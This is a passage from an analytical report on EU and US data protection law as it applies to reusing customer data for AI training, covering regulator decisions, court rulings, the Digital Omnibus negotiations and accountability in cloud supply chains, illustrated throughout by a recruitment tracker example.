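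The French data protection authority, the CNIL, set out the steps most clearly in guidance of 12 January 2022, which datenrecht.ch's *CNIL* summarises. A maker that wanted to reuse the notes would proceed as follows:

1. The maker tells the agency which data it wants and what for. The agency can't give blanket permission for all future reuse.
2. The agency applies the compatibility test to that particular reuse. If the reuse fails, the agency must refuse. If it passes, the agency may still refuse.
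3. The agency gives its permission in writing and informs the candidates.
4. The maker becomes the controller for the reuse, with all of a controller's duties.

The CNIL accepts that reusing data to improve a cloud service could be compatible with the original purpose, given safeguards such as anonymising the data where the processor doesn't need to identify people. It thinks reuse for marketing would hardly ever be compatible.

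Standard cloud contracts fit these steps badly. A provider with hundreds of thousands of customers publishes a notice and sets a default without waiting for each customer to run a test. Most of Atlassian's customers can't refuse to contribute metadata. Where this metadata is still personal data, they lack the freedom to refuse that the CNIL assumes they have.

Some processors have tried to avoid the problem by having customers "instruct" them to anonymise the data, which the processors then use as they please. Lewis Silkin's *CNIL Opines on Processors' Ability to Reuse Personal Data* describes this as an established workaround that had never been properly tested before the French guidance. The workaround is weak because anonymising personal data is itself processing, and if only the processor benefits, a regulator may doubt that the customer really decided on it. The French guidance doesn't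 bind regulators elsewhere.

### Danish schools and Google

For more than six years, a dispute over school laptops in Denmark tested the distinction between delivering a service and improving it. In 2019, a father in the municipality of Helsingør found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. According to The Local (2024), a friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message. The father complained to the Danish data protection authority, which began to examine what the municipality let Google do with pupils' data.

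On 14 July 2022, the Danish data protection authority banned the municipality of Helsingør from processing personal data with Google's Chromebook laptops and Workspace for Education, a package of email, document and other tools. EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022) lists infringements involving risk assessment and transfers of data outside the EU, among others. The authority suspended the ban in September. By late October, it had ordered Helsingør and 52 other municipalities to work out which data went to Google and when Google acted as a controller.

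The municipalities' association, KL, finished its answer in June 2023. Google was a processor for the content that pupils created in Workspace, and promised not to use it for marketing or to improve its products. But it was a controller for "service data", mainly technical records of how pupils used Workspace, and for all personal data in the Chrome browser and the ChromeOS operating system. Most of the data Google used for its own purposes was therefore metadata, much as it was at Atlassian.

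On 30 January 2024, Datatilsynet decided which purposes could justify passing this data on (*Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education*, 2024). It accepted delivering the services, making them more secure and reliable, communicating with the municipalities and meeting legal obligations. It rejected maintaining and improving the products, measuring the performance of ChromeOS and the browser, and developing new features.

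KL argued that schools couldn't prepare pupils for the future with outdated tools, and that suppliers need usage data to keep tools up to date. The authority agreed that the tools had to keep developing. But Google also offers ChromeOS and Chrome to the general public, so improving them strengthened its position in the whole market. The data also came from children who had to use the tools. The authority found no sign that parliament had meant schools to supply data for this purpose. Google said its engineers looked only at overall patterns in pseudonymised data. The authority accepted that this made the use less intrusive, but still found no legal basis for it.

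KL also argued that the municipalities needed a legal basis only for the data that Google required to deliver the service. Any other use was Google's own further processing, which Google would have to justify. The authority disagreed, because the contracts already provided for those other uses. A customer must have a legal ground for every purpose it knows about when it hands over the data. It would be different if the recipient thought of a new purpose only later. By this reasoning, the agency couldn't treat training as solely the maker's responsibility if the tracker's terms announced it. The authority added that neither a supplier's market position nor the use of a standard product excuses a breach.

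Other parts of the decision apply less readily to private companies. Public authorities generally need a basis in legislation for what they do, and this case depended on Denmark's law on schools. The agency could try other grounds, such as legitimate interests.

The municipalities had until 1 August 2024 to comply. They could stop sending the data, persuade Google not to use it for the rejected purposes, or wait for parliament to pass a clear enough law. Google gave way in June, and the authority then declared that the municipalities had met the order, according to the news site DK Nyt (2024).

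The authority still had to examine Google's subprocessors outside the EU. On 29 January 2026, it expressed "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities, as Goldschmieding (2026) reports in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*. It warned them that they would probably be breaking the law if they hadn't applied KL's settings, which switch off the uses that lack a legal basis. It also warned about weaker data protection at subprocessors abroad. The authority said the municipalities could have avoided the case by making the necessary checks before buying the products. A controller can't lawfully buy and use a product if it can't find out what the product does with personal data.

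Changing supplier wouldn't have solved the problem. In February 2024, Denmark's data protection authority said schools planning to move to Microsoft 365 would have to address a "corresponding issue", according to IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024).

### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's institutions, which have their own data protection regulation with rules on purpose much like the GDPR's. In May 2021, the EDPS began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, and it issued a decision on 8 March 2024.

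The EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) states that the Commission's licence agreement didn't make clear which types of personal data Microsoft could collect for which purposes. The Commission also failed to ensure that Microsoft acted only on documented instructions when providing its services, and it never assessed whether the purposes of further processing were compatible with the original ones.

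According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the EDPS considered "processing for business operations" too imprecise to serve as an instruction, and the purposes the Commission had failed to assess included the "ongoing improvement" of Microsoft's products. The EDPS was therefore criticising the Commission for skipping the compatibility test, not ruling that product improvement would fail it.

The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and ordered it to comply by 9 December 2024. From that date, the Commission also had to suspend data flows to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subprocessors in countries whose data protection the EU hasn't recognised as adequate. The Commission and Microsoft each challenged the decision in court, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*, but also changed their contract.

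The Commission filed a compliance report in December 2024 and further amendments on 3 July 2025, and the EDPS closed the case on 11 July. In his letter *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, the Supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2025), found that the Commission had now specified the data and the purposes, given binding instructions to Microsoft and its subprocessors, and taken measures to keep the purposes clear if Microsoft changed how its services worked. He concluded that Microsoft would process the data only to provide its services to the Commission, except where the law required compatible further processing in the public interest.

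The result shows that a large supplier can narrow its purposes when a customer insists. PPC Land, a trade publication that criticised the closure, objects that commercial customers lack the leverage the Commission had. A recruitment agency with a dozen staff can't expect the maker of its tracker to rewrite a contract for it. The Danish municipalities got their concession from Google by negotiating together under a regulator's deadline.

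### California's service-provider rule

California gives providers more freedom to improve their services. Under section 7050 of the California Consumer Privacy Act regulations, a service provider may use personal information it receives from a business for the purposes named in their contract and for a few others, such as security. Even if the contract doesn't mention it, the provider may also use the information internally to "build or improve the quality of the services" it provides to that business, as long as it doesn't use the information to perform services for anyone else.

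The regulations give the example of a company that sends marketing emails for a business. The company may study how recipients respond and improve its service for every client, but it may not use that business's mailing list to send emails for another client. California therefore allows by default some pooling that the CNIL would permit only after a test and written permission.

The rule is hard to apply to a trained model. A tracker that learned from clicks which search results are useful would resemble the email company. If the maker trained a screening model on the text of candidates' files, it could argue that other agencies received only the improvement. But if the model could reproduce the candidate's file for a rival, the maker would arguably be using her information to serve that rival, which the rule forbids. Many small agencies also fall below the Act's size threshold for businesses.

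### Data sold in insolvency

A bankrupt company may sell its data to a buyer with no interest in the original purpose. Spirit Airlines, an American discount carrier, stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won the auction for Spirit's business data with a bid of $10 million and plans to use the data to improve its AI models (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). Mercor.io, an AI company, had offered $7.5 million. Google had obtained approval for the purchase by 20 November (Broderick, 2026, *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*).

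Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines data covers emails, spreadsheets, bookings, frequent flyer records and information about employees. Tom's Hardware's *Google buys Spirit Airlines data for AI training for just $10 million* reports hundreds of millions of emails and billions of flight pricing records. The link between running an airline and training a general AI model is weak, and a passenger who wrote to complain about a lost bag can't have expected the message to be used for training.

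The parties rely on de-identification. CNN's *Google is buying all of Spirit Airlines' data to feed its AI models* (2026) cites a court filing according to which the data has been stripped of anything that would identify individuals, and reports Google's confirmation that it would receive no personal information. If every record is free of personal information, European purpose limitation wouldn't apply to what Google receives. Pricing records should be easy to de-identify, but emails are much harder, and outsiders have no way to check hundreds of millions of them.

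American law has no general rule of purpose limitation, but bankruptcy law has a narrow one. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy prohibited transferring customers' personal information, the company may sell that information only in line with the policy or after a court reviews and approves the sale. The rule protects people who bought something for personal use, including most passengers but not the employees whose emails Spirit kept.

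The FTC had earlier proposed a stricter condition for Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list in 2000 after promising never to share it. The proposed settlement would have let Toysmart sell the list only together with the whole business, to a buyer in a related market that agreed to follow Toysmart's privacy policy. Google would have struggled to meet such a condition if it had wanted identifiable passenger records, because it doesn't run an airline.

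The sale of Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, comes closer to meeting it. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the service would keep running and users' data would move with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

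A buyer that keeps the service running can use the chats for much the same purpose as the seller did. Training an unrelated product on them would be a new purpose, and a sensitive one, because people may tell an AI companion things they have told nobody else. The promise to exclude minors protects them whatever the buyer does later, but adults depend on the terms the buyer adopts.

If the maker of the agency's tracker went bankrupt in Europe, the candidate's notes shouldn't be for sale, because Article 28 requires a processor to return or delete its customer's data when the service ends. But a shared model already trained on the notes would be the maker's own asset, and a buyer might well pay more for it than for the tracker.

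### Models with no fixed purpose

Purpose limitation assumes that a controller knows in advance what it wants the data for. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't, because it may discover only after training that the model can translate contracts or find faults in code. Tal Zarsky argues in *Incompatible* (2017) that the rule conflicts with the analysis of large datasets, whose value often lies in patterns nobody was looking for. The tracker's maker might find, for example, that a common phrase in job advertisements puts off good applicants. It would never learn this if it could analyse the notes only for purposes listed beforehand.

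Regulators say that a developer can specify a purpose without listing every use. In its later guidance on AI, the CNIL asks developers to state the type of system and its technically feasible functions. "Developing a generative AI" would be too vague, but developing a language model that answers questions and drafts text would be specific enough. The ICO treats developing a model and deploying it in a particular product as separate purposes, so a developer can assess a new use when it comes up.

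The objection is also weaker for customer data than for models in general. The maker may not know everything its model will do, but it knows before training starts that it will be using notes written for one agency to build a product for others. It could ask agencies to contribute notes for that purpose and to tell new candidates about it, though this would probably make the pool smaller.

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier worry that purpose limitation covers too little, because a company can reuse or sell a trained model for purposes far from those its data was collected for. A model built to match candidates with jobs might later help an insurer guess who has a bad back. If the model counts as anonymous, data protection law may not restrict its sale. They propose attaching the purpose to the model as well as to the data, so that whoever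 acquired the model would have to keep to that purpose. This would suit a recruitment model fairly well, but it is hard to see what purpose a developer could attach to a general-purpose model that would meaningfully limit its use without making it far less useful.

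## Legitimate interests: training without consent

To train a shared model without asking every candidate for consent, the tracker's maker needs another legal ground. Providers often rely on legitimate interests, though Cornelißen notes that whether this is lawful for AI training has been disputed.

### The three-step test

Under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, the controller must pursue a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's. The processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. Controllers usually record their reasoning in a legitimate interests assessment before they start processing.

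The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 applies this test to AI models and also covers anonymity. The Irish regulator requested the opinion, according to William Fry's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection*.

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and a system to detect fraud. In a 2024 case about the Dutch lawn tennis association, which had sold its members' details to sponsors, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it isn't against the law. "Building an assistant that writes better summaries of candidate files" would therefore qualify, but "exploring future uses of AI" would probably be too vague.

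Necessity is harder to show. The controller has to ask whether it could achieve the same result with less personal data, or none. In the tennis case, the court pointed out that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. An agency talks to its candidates regularly, so it could ask them too.

Suppose the maker's assistant makes a mistake in 10% of its summaries. Training it on 20,000 notes from candidates who agreed lowers the rate to 6%, and training it on all ten million notes in the tracker lowers it to 5.8%. The maker would struggle to argue that the other 9.98 million notes were necessary. The maker would have a much better case if the notes from candidates who agreed had barely helped.

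### Which facts tip the balance

Even necessary training fails the test if the candidate's interests override the maker's. Under the EDPB's opinion, the balance depends on what the data reveals, how its use could affect people, and what they could reasonably expect. Their expectations depend on where the data came from and on their relationship with the controller. Disclosing a use in a privacy notice isn't necessarily enough to make people expect it.

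*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned data that Meta collected about Facebook users' activity outside Facebook. The Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override the users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its effect on them and the fact that they couldn't reasonably expect it.

The candidate's position is stronger than theirs in some ways. She has no relationship with the tracker's maker, she spoke in confidence, and a leak could lose her a job. The notes also contain other people's opinions of her, which she may never have seen. The maker can argue that training improves summaries for every agency and perhaps helps recruiters notice candidates they would otherwise have overlooked. These benefits count, but they are modest and go mostly to people other than her.

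The maker could improve its chances by removing employers' names and health details, training with differential privacy, telling candidates two months in advance and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. The EDPB lists pseudonymisation, an unconditional opt-out and a delay between collecting data and using it among the measures that can help a company pass the balancing test. It doesn't count measures that the GDPR already requires, so the maker couldn't rely on ordinary security or a standard privacy notice.

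With all those changes, training on routine parts of the notes, such as how recruiters lay out a summary, might pass the legitimate interests test, but training on the full text probably wouldn't, because the candidate still wouldn't expect it.

Her injury raises a separate problem, because legitimate interests isn't among the exceptions in Article 9 that allow companies to process health data. In the 2023 Meta case, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, Article 9's ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. The maker would have to remove the remark about her back before training or find an exception.

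### The right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but they must give reasons relating to their particular situation. The candidate could cite the injury or the fact that her current employer doesn't know she is leaving. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. The maker would find it hard to show a compelling need for one file among millions.

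Objecting is therefore legally easier than it sounds, but it may be difficult in practice. The maker must tell her about this right clearly and separately from other information, but it has no relationship with her and may not have identified which email addresses in the notes are hers. The agency could pass on the notice, but if it doesn't, she won't know there is anything to object to. Objecting before training keeps her file out of the model, while objecting later raises the question of how to remove it.

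A customer's opt-out does not replace the individual's right to object. If the agency's administrator leaves training switched on, the candidate can still object, and the maker needs a way to find and exclude only her file.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The best-known European judgment on AI training without consent came from the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on 23 May 2025. Meta planned to start training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users on 27 May. The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction to stop it, and the court refused.

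The court found that Meta was pursuing a legitimate interest and had no equally effective way to achieve it with less intrusion. It reasoned that training needs large amounts of data and that nobody could reliably anonymise all of it. Drawing on the EDPB's opinion, the court weighed Meta's interest against those of the people whose data it would use, and counted Meta's safeguards in its favour. Meta would use only posts that were already public, remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let users object or make their posts private.

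The facts that helped Meta are mostly missing from the agency's notes:

| | Public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Notes on a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Usually the user herself | A recruiter |
| Readers before training | Anyone, including search engines | People at the agency with access to the file |
| Relationship with the company that trains | She has an account | None |
| Ways to keep data out | Objecting, or making posts private | Objecting, if somebody tells her |

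Some of the court's reasoning also applies here. If the court is right, a company may have a legitimate interest in training a commercial model, and doesn't have to prove first that every record is anonymous. The court also allowed the training even though users' posts inevitably mention other people, including children. The maker could argue from this that data about people without accounts isn't automatically excluded. But the court's assessment depended heavily on the posts being public, which confidential notes are not.

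The ruling is also limited as a precedent. The Cologne court decided in urgent proceedings, after a summary examination and without asking the Court of Justice for guidance. In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because the matter was not urgent. Its decision therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the Cologne ruling on the main question.

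The Cologne court's reasoning looks weakest on sensitive data. It held that the ban in Article 9 applied to data about people mentioned in other users' posts only once those people asked Meta to remove it. In December 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. That case was about publishing, not training, but it makes it harder to argue that a company can wait for a complaint before acting. A maker that knows its customers write about candidates' health would be in a worse position than Meta was.

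### Supervision in Ireland

The Cologne court noted that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta, had taken no action to stop the training. But Meta had paused its training plans at the commission's request in June 2024, and in May 2025 the commission reported that Meta had since improved its notices and made its objection form easier to use.

Much of the regulator's work on AI takes this form. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. Companies bring their plans to the regulator voluntarily, outside any formal inquiry, and it tries to influence the design before any processing starts. The report describes a significant increase in such contacts over the period, partly because of generative AI. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan, quoted in Linkomies's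 *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, said that by May 2026 AI accounted for 25% of the regulator's engagement with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that share.

Together, these figures imply that about a fifth of the contacts concern generative AI. They measure the regulator's workload, not how often a company's balancing test was sound. A company that launches a product after such talks has received advice, not a ruling that its legal ground is valid. Early advice can still protect people better than a penalty years later, because the company can change what goes into the model. The regulator also does not accept every kind of training data, as its December 2026 position on private messages shows.

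### From Article 88c to Article 88 bis

To settle the dispute over legal grounds, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the article as confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. Companies would still have to apply the balancing test, and people would have an unconditional right to object.

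The Council's position changed twice. In April 2026, it rejected Article 88c in its draft, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By June, the draft mentioned legitimate interests only in a recital. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. They can guide interpretation but don't create rights or duties. Germany argued in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) that the recital "only works in combination with the legal basis in Article 88c". Czechia called the article's return essential.

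The Council was expected to settle its position at the end of June. It took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The article returned in the autumn as Article 88 bis, and the member states' ambassadors agreed the text on 21 October, two weeks after a first attempt failed. Rijo identifies the agreed text as document 14756/26.

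As Cornelißen summarises it, Article 88 bis lets companies process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests, when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The balancing test still applies because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Article 88 bis also requires safeguards and gives people the Article 21 right to object to any processing for AI, whatever its legal ground.

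That last point slightly extends current law, under which the general right to object covers only processing based on legitimate interests or a public task. But for training based on legitimate interests, the Council's version gives people a weaker right to object than the Commission's did. The candidate would still have to explain her particular situation, and the maker could still refuse if it had compelling grounds.

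She might also find it harder to discover that the maker holds her data, because the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded in November that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights, as netzpolitik.org reports under *Digitaler Omnibus*.

Article 88 bis provides a legal ground for training, but the maker would still need the agency's permission to reuse the notes.

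### Sensitive data in the Council's text

The Council's text adds a narrow exception to the ban on processing sensitive data. It covers only residual data that is in training material incidentally, and a company may not collect such data deliberately. A company that finds any must delete it or, if deletion isn't technically possible, prevent it from appearing in the model's outputs or reaching third parties.

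If the tracker holds a million notes and 50,000 of them mention someone's health, a filter that catches 99% of those would miss 500. The exception seems designed for those 500, provided the maker made a serious effort to find the rest. It would be much harder to apply to a maker that skipped the filter, because anyone who trains on recruitment notes knows that some will mention injuries.

*Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), an open letter from central and eastern European business groups and others, objects to this "identify-to-avoid" approach, under which companies must search for sensitive data in order to keep it out. The letter, written in September about an earlier draft, argues that this burdens developers without helping the people concerned. The candidate would clearly benefit if the maker found and deleted the reference to her back, though the objection may hold for a stray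 remark on a public website.

The letter also objects that the draft excluded any data that users give a model once it is in operation, since operators can't control what people type. If this exclusion stayed in the final text, the maker couldn't use the exception to train on health details in recruiters' requests to the assistant and would need another basis in Article 9.

### Legal certainty or "digital expropriation"

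Supporters argue that companies need legal certainty. The business groups warned that a recital would let each member state interpret the law differently, and that small developers faced long and expensive assessments with uncertain results. The law firm Noerr writes in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that relying on consent is barely workable in practice. White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said the whole package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

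In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS saw no need for the new provision, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a summary of the negotiating positions. The EDPB had accepted more than a year earlier that legitimate interests could cover AI training. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR had deliberately avoided special rules for particular technologies, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and to anonymise it.

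The harshest critic was noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Its *AI* (2026) calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In its reading, the law would automatically assume that a company's interest prevails whenever the company uses data "in the context of AI", even for people who were never its customers and for messages they wrote decades ago. The group dismisses the safeguards because Article 21 and the general duty in Article 24 to take technical and organisational measures would apply anyway.

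noyb is largely right about the safeguards for training based on legitimate interests. Its claim that the processing would automatically be lawful goes too far if the balancing test remains. But the wording could still affect the result. A judge who reads in the GDPR itself that AI training can rest on legitimate interests may be less inclined to find that a particular company's training doesn't.

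The supporters' case is also weak, because if companies still have to carry out the balancing test, small developers will still need the assessments that the business groups complain about. Article 88 bis would settle whether legitimate interests can ever cover AI training, a question the EDPB had already answered. It wouldn't settle whether training on the tracker's ten million confidential notes passes the balancing test. A list of allowed or forbidden uses would give the tracker's maker more certainty, but neither side has proposed one.

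noyb also expects the change to benefit American technology companies more than European ones, which have less data and capital. It warns that data collected by European companies but processed on foreign platforms could flow to providers in the United States or China. This is the situation of an agency that keeps its notes in an American tracker. The agency's contract might prevent such a transfer, though only if it limits what the provider can do with the data.

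### The vote and the next stage

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Three states can't block a decision that needs a qualified majority. Germany had pushed hard for Article 88c, however, and noyb reports that the text passed with German support. Rudl and noyb may be describing different things, since Germany supported the AI provision but opposed the package around it.

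The German government's reported objections were about other parts of the text. It thought the package protected trade secrets too weakly, and it wanted an assessment of how the new cookie rules would affect the economy. It had also proposed exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether, which even some of its allies didn't support. Estonia, by contrast, had opposed special treatment for AI. The three votes against therefore don't show shared opposition to training without consent.

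The European Parliament is divided too. Ströbele Romero reports that its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection. Salla, a conservative, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. She would also prefer European data to stay with European companies, so she shares part of noyb's worry about who would benefit.

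Parliament's position is due in February 2027. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect, a maker that wants to train on candidates' notes has to pass the existing test.

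## Accountability when several companies handle the data

Suppose a client company turns the candidate down, and its manager lets slip that he has heard about her bad back. She complains to the agency, which can think of four explanations:

| What may have happened | Who could confirm it | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter sent the summary to the wrong client | The agency | Its own email |
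| A fault in the tracker let another customer open her file | The tracker's maker | Access and search logs |
| Someone stole prompts that the cloud host had kept | The host | Records of who opened the stored prompts |
| A shared model trained on the notes repeated hers | The maker | The training data and tests of the model |

The agency can check only the first explanation, and the candidate can't check any of them. If every company reports finding no fault in its own systems, she still won't know who revealed her injury.

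### Cause, liability and accountability

A company is accountable if it has to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. He calls the party that explains itself the "actor" and the party that judges it the "forum", which may be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the person harmed. Any accountability arrangement has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

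The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that responsibility has several other meanings that overlap with this one. A company is causally responsible for the leak if something it did or failed to do led to it. It is to blame if that conduct was also faulty. It is legally liable if the law requires it to pay compensation or a penalty.

Fault, liability and accountability for a leak can fall on different companies. Suppose a recruitment agency stores a candidate's data with a cloud host. An engineer at the host might cause a leak by misconfiguring a server, while the law makes the agency compensate the candidate. The host might also pay the candidate a settlement without explaining what happened. It would then have been liable without being accountable, and the candidate would not know whether the leak could happen again.

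### Many hands and the accountability horizon

Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers would make it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm. She called one obstacle the problem of "many hands". Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues later described four levels of this problem, all of which apply to the tracker. No single person at the maker decides everything the tracker does. Separate teams write the search, the permissions and the assistant, partly with other people's code. The tracker also depends on outside systems, such as the host's model service. Finally, a hardware fault can look like a software fault.

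Nissenbaum described three more obstacles. Developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. Machine learning has made the first excuse more plausible, because even a carefully built model makes some mistakes. Blaming the computer failed for Air Canada in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

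Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that cloud services have changed the problem since 1996. A software company used to build other firms' components into a finished product, whereas a tracker's maker now sends requests to systems that other companies continue to run and can change at any time. The companies involved may differ from one request to the next, for example if the assistant calls a transcription service only when a file contains a recording.

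Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see along the chain. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. The agency knows the maker and may know the host. The host knows how its service works, but doesn't know that a particular block of text is a recruiter's confidential note. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the service works and what the data is, and in many chains no company knows both.

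Each company in a chain may add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only its own. If the maker has told the model to mention anything relevant to fitness for work, the agency will see the injury in a summary without knowing why the model included it.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why warnings fail to reach the end of a supply chain. Suppliers keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when their products are combined. The third reason applies to the prompt cache that rival agencies might share through the maker's single account.

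The companies also depend on each other unequally. The agency can't work without its tracker, but the tracker's maker would hardly notice losing a dozen users. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this imbalance lets large providers dictate contract terms, and that the usual legal labels obscure it. The law typically treats the small customer as the controller and the large provider as its processor.

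### A map of 4,520 organisations

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) have tried to find out who supplies whom. For every month since November 2022, their program searched Google for news of partnerships and deals involving 36 model developers and related companies. A language model then extracted relationships, such as an investment or the supply of a model, from more than 13,000 documents. After removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names, the researchers had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links up to the end of October 2026. They count a relationship once for each month in which a document reports it.

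Among the 3,677 companies with established links to other companies, the 10% with the most links accounted for 80% of all links. Google had the most, followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of all the companies' shares of the links. Two companies with half the links each would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal companies that would produce it, in this case 2. The whole network scored 0.020, equivalent to about 51 equal companies. The equivalent number was about 18 for hardware and computing power, where 740 companies were active, and about 28 for models, where 1,204 were active.

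The evidence that concentration is high is stronger than the evidence that it is rising. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is rising, and the share of the best-connected tenth of companies has grown since the end of 2023. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also trended upwards, which suggests that concentration is falling.

The data seems accurate for the relationships it covers. The researchers checked 50 by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Four sources were unavailable or couldn't be checked for other reasons, and one relationship had the wrong status. Coverage is a bigger problem because the searches were in English and started from large AI companies, and public documents leave out private deals. The links also count reported relationships, not market share.

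The map shows the candidate that one fault or change of terms at a large provider could affect people in many chains. It can't show where her own note went, because a link between a host and a software company means only that one supplied the other at some point, not that a particular customer's data passed between them.

The map also can't show how people inside these companies see their duties. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed AI engineers for a 2023 study. According to Cen and colleagues' summary, working on separate modules can lead people to take responsibility only for the part they directly control.

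### The duty to check every subprocessor

The GDPR puts the first duty on the customer, which must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees. In 2024, the Danish data protection authority, which still had to examine Google's subprocessors in the schools case, asked the EDPB how far down the chain this duty goes. *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) concludes that the duty covers every subprocessor in the chain.

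The controller must always have readily available the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor, and a description of what each one does, according to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*. It must also check that all of them can meet the GDPR's requirements. IAPP's *Controllers processors and subprocessors in chains* explains that this check is required even when the risk is low, though it can then be less thorough. The controller decides case by case whether it needs to read the contracts between its processor and the subprocessors, according to Mondaq's *Notable developments in the interpretation of key GDPR concepts*.

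These lists can get long. If the maker has 24 subprocessors and each uses five companies of its own, the agency's list has 145 names, including the maker's. The maker must supply the details, but the agency has to assess them. An agency of a dozen recruiters can read a security certificate but can't test a cloud host. Lewicki and colleagues likewise argue that customers of AI services in general often lack the information, skills and control to find faults or fix them.

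The agency could give the authority a full list of suppliers on the first day after the leak, but the list wouldn't show which of them had leaked the note. The agency has no contract with the host, so it would have to send its questions through the maker. Once the maker knows of a breach, it must tell the agency without undue delay, and the agency then normally has 72 hours to notify the authority. If the host never notices the theft, neither deadline starts.

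In a 2023 case about hackers who had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The burden of proof may therefore fall on the company that knows the least about the systems handling the data, and its ignorance can count against it.

### Joint controllers

The Court of Justice has twice held that a company shares responsibility for data it never sees. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. The court held the company jointly responsible for this processing because it had set up the page and influenced which statistics Facebook produced. The court added that joint responsibility does not necessarily mean equal responsibility.

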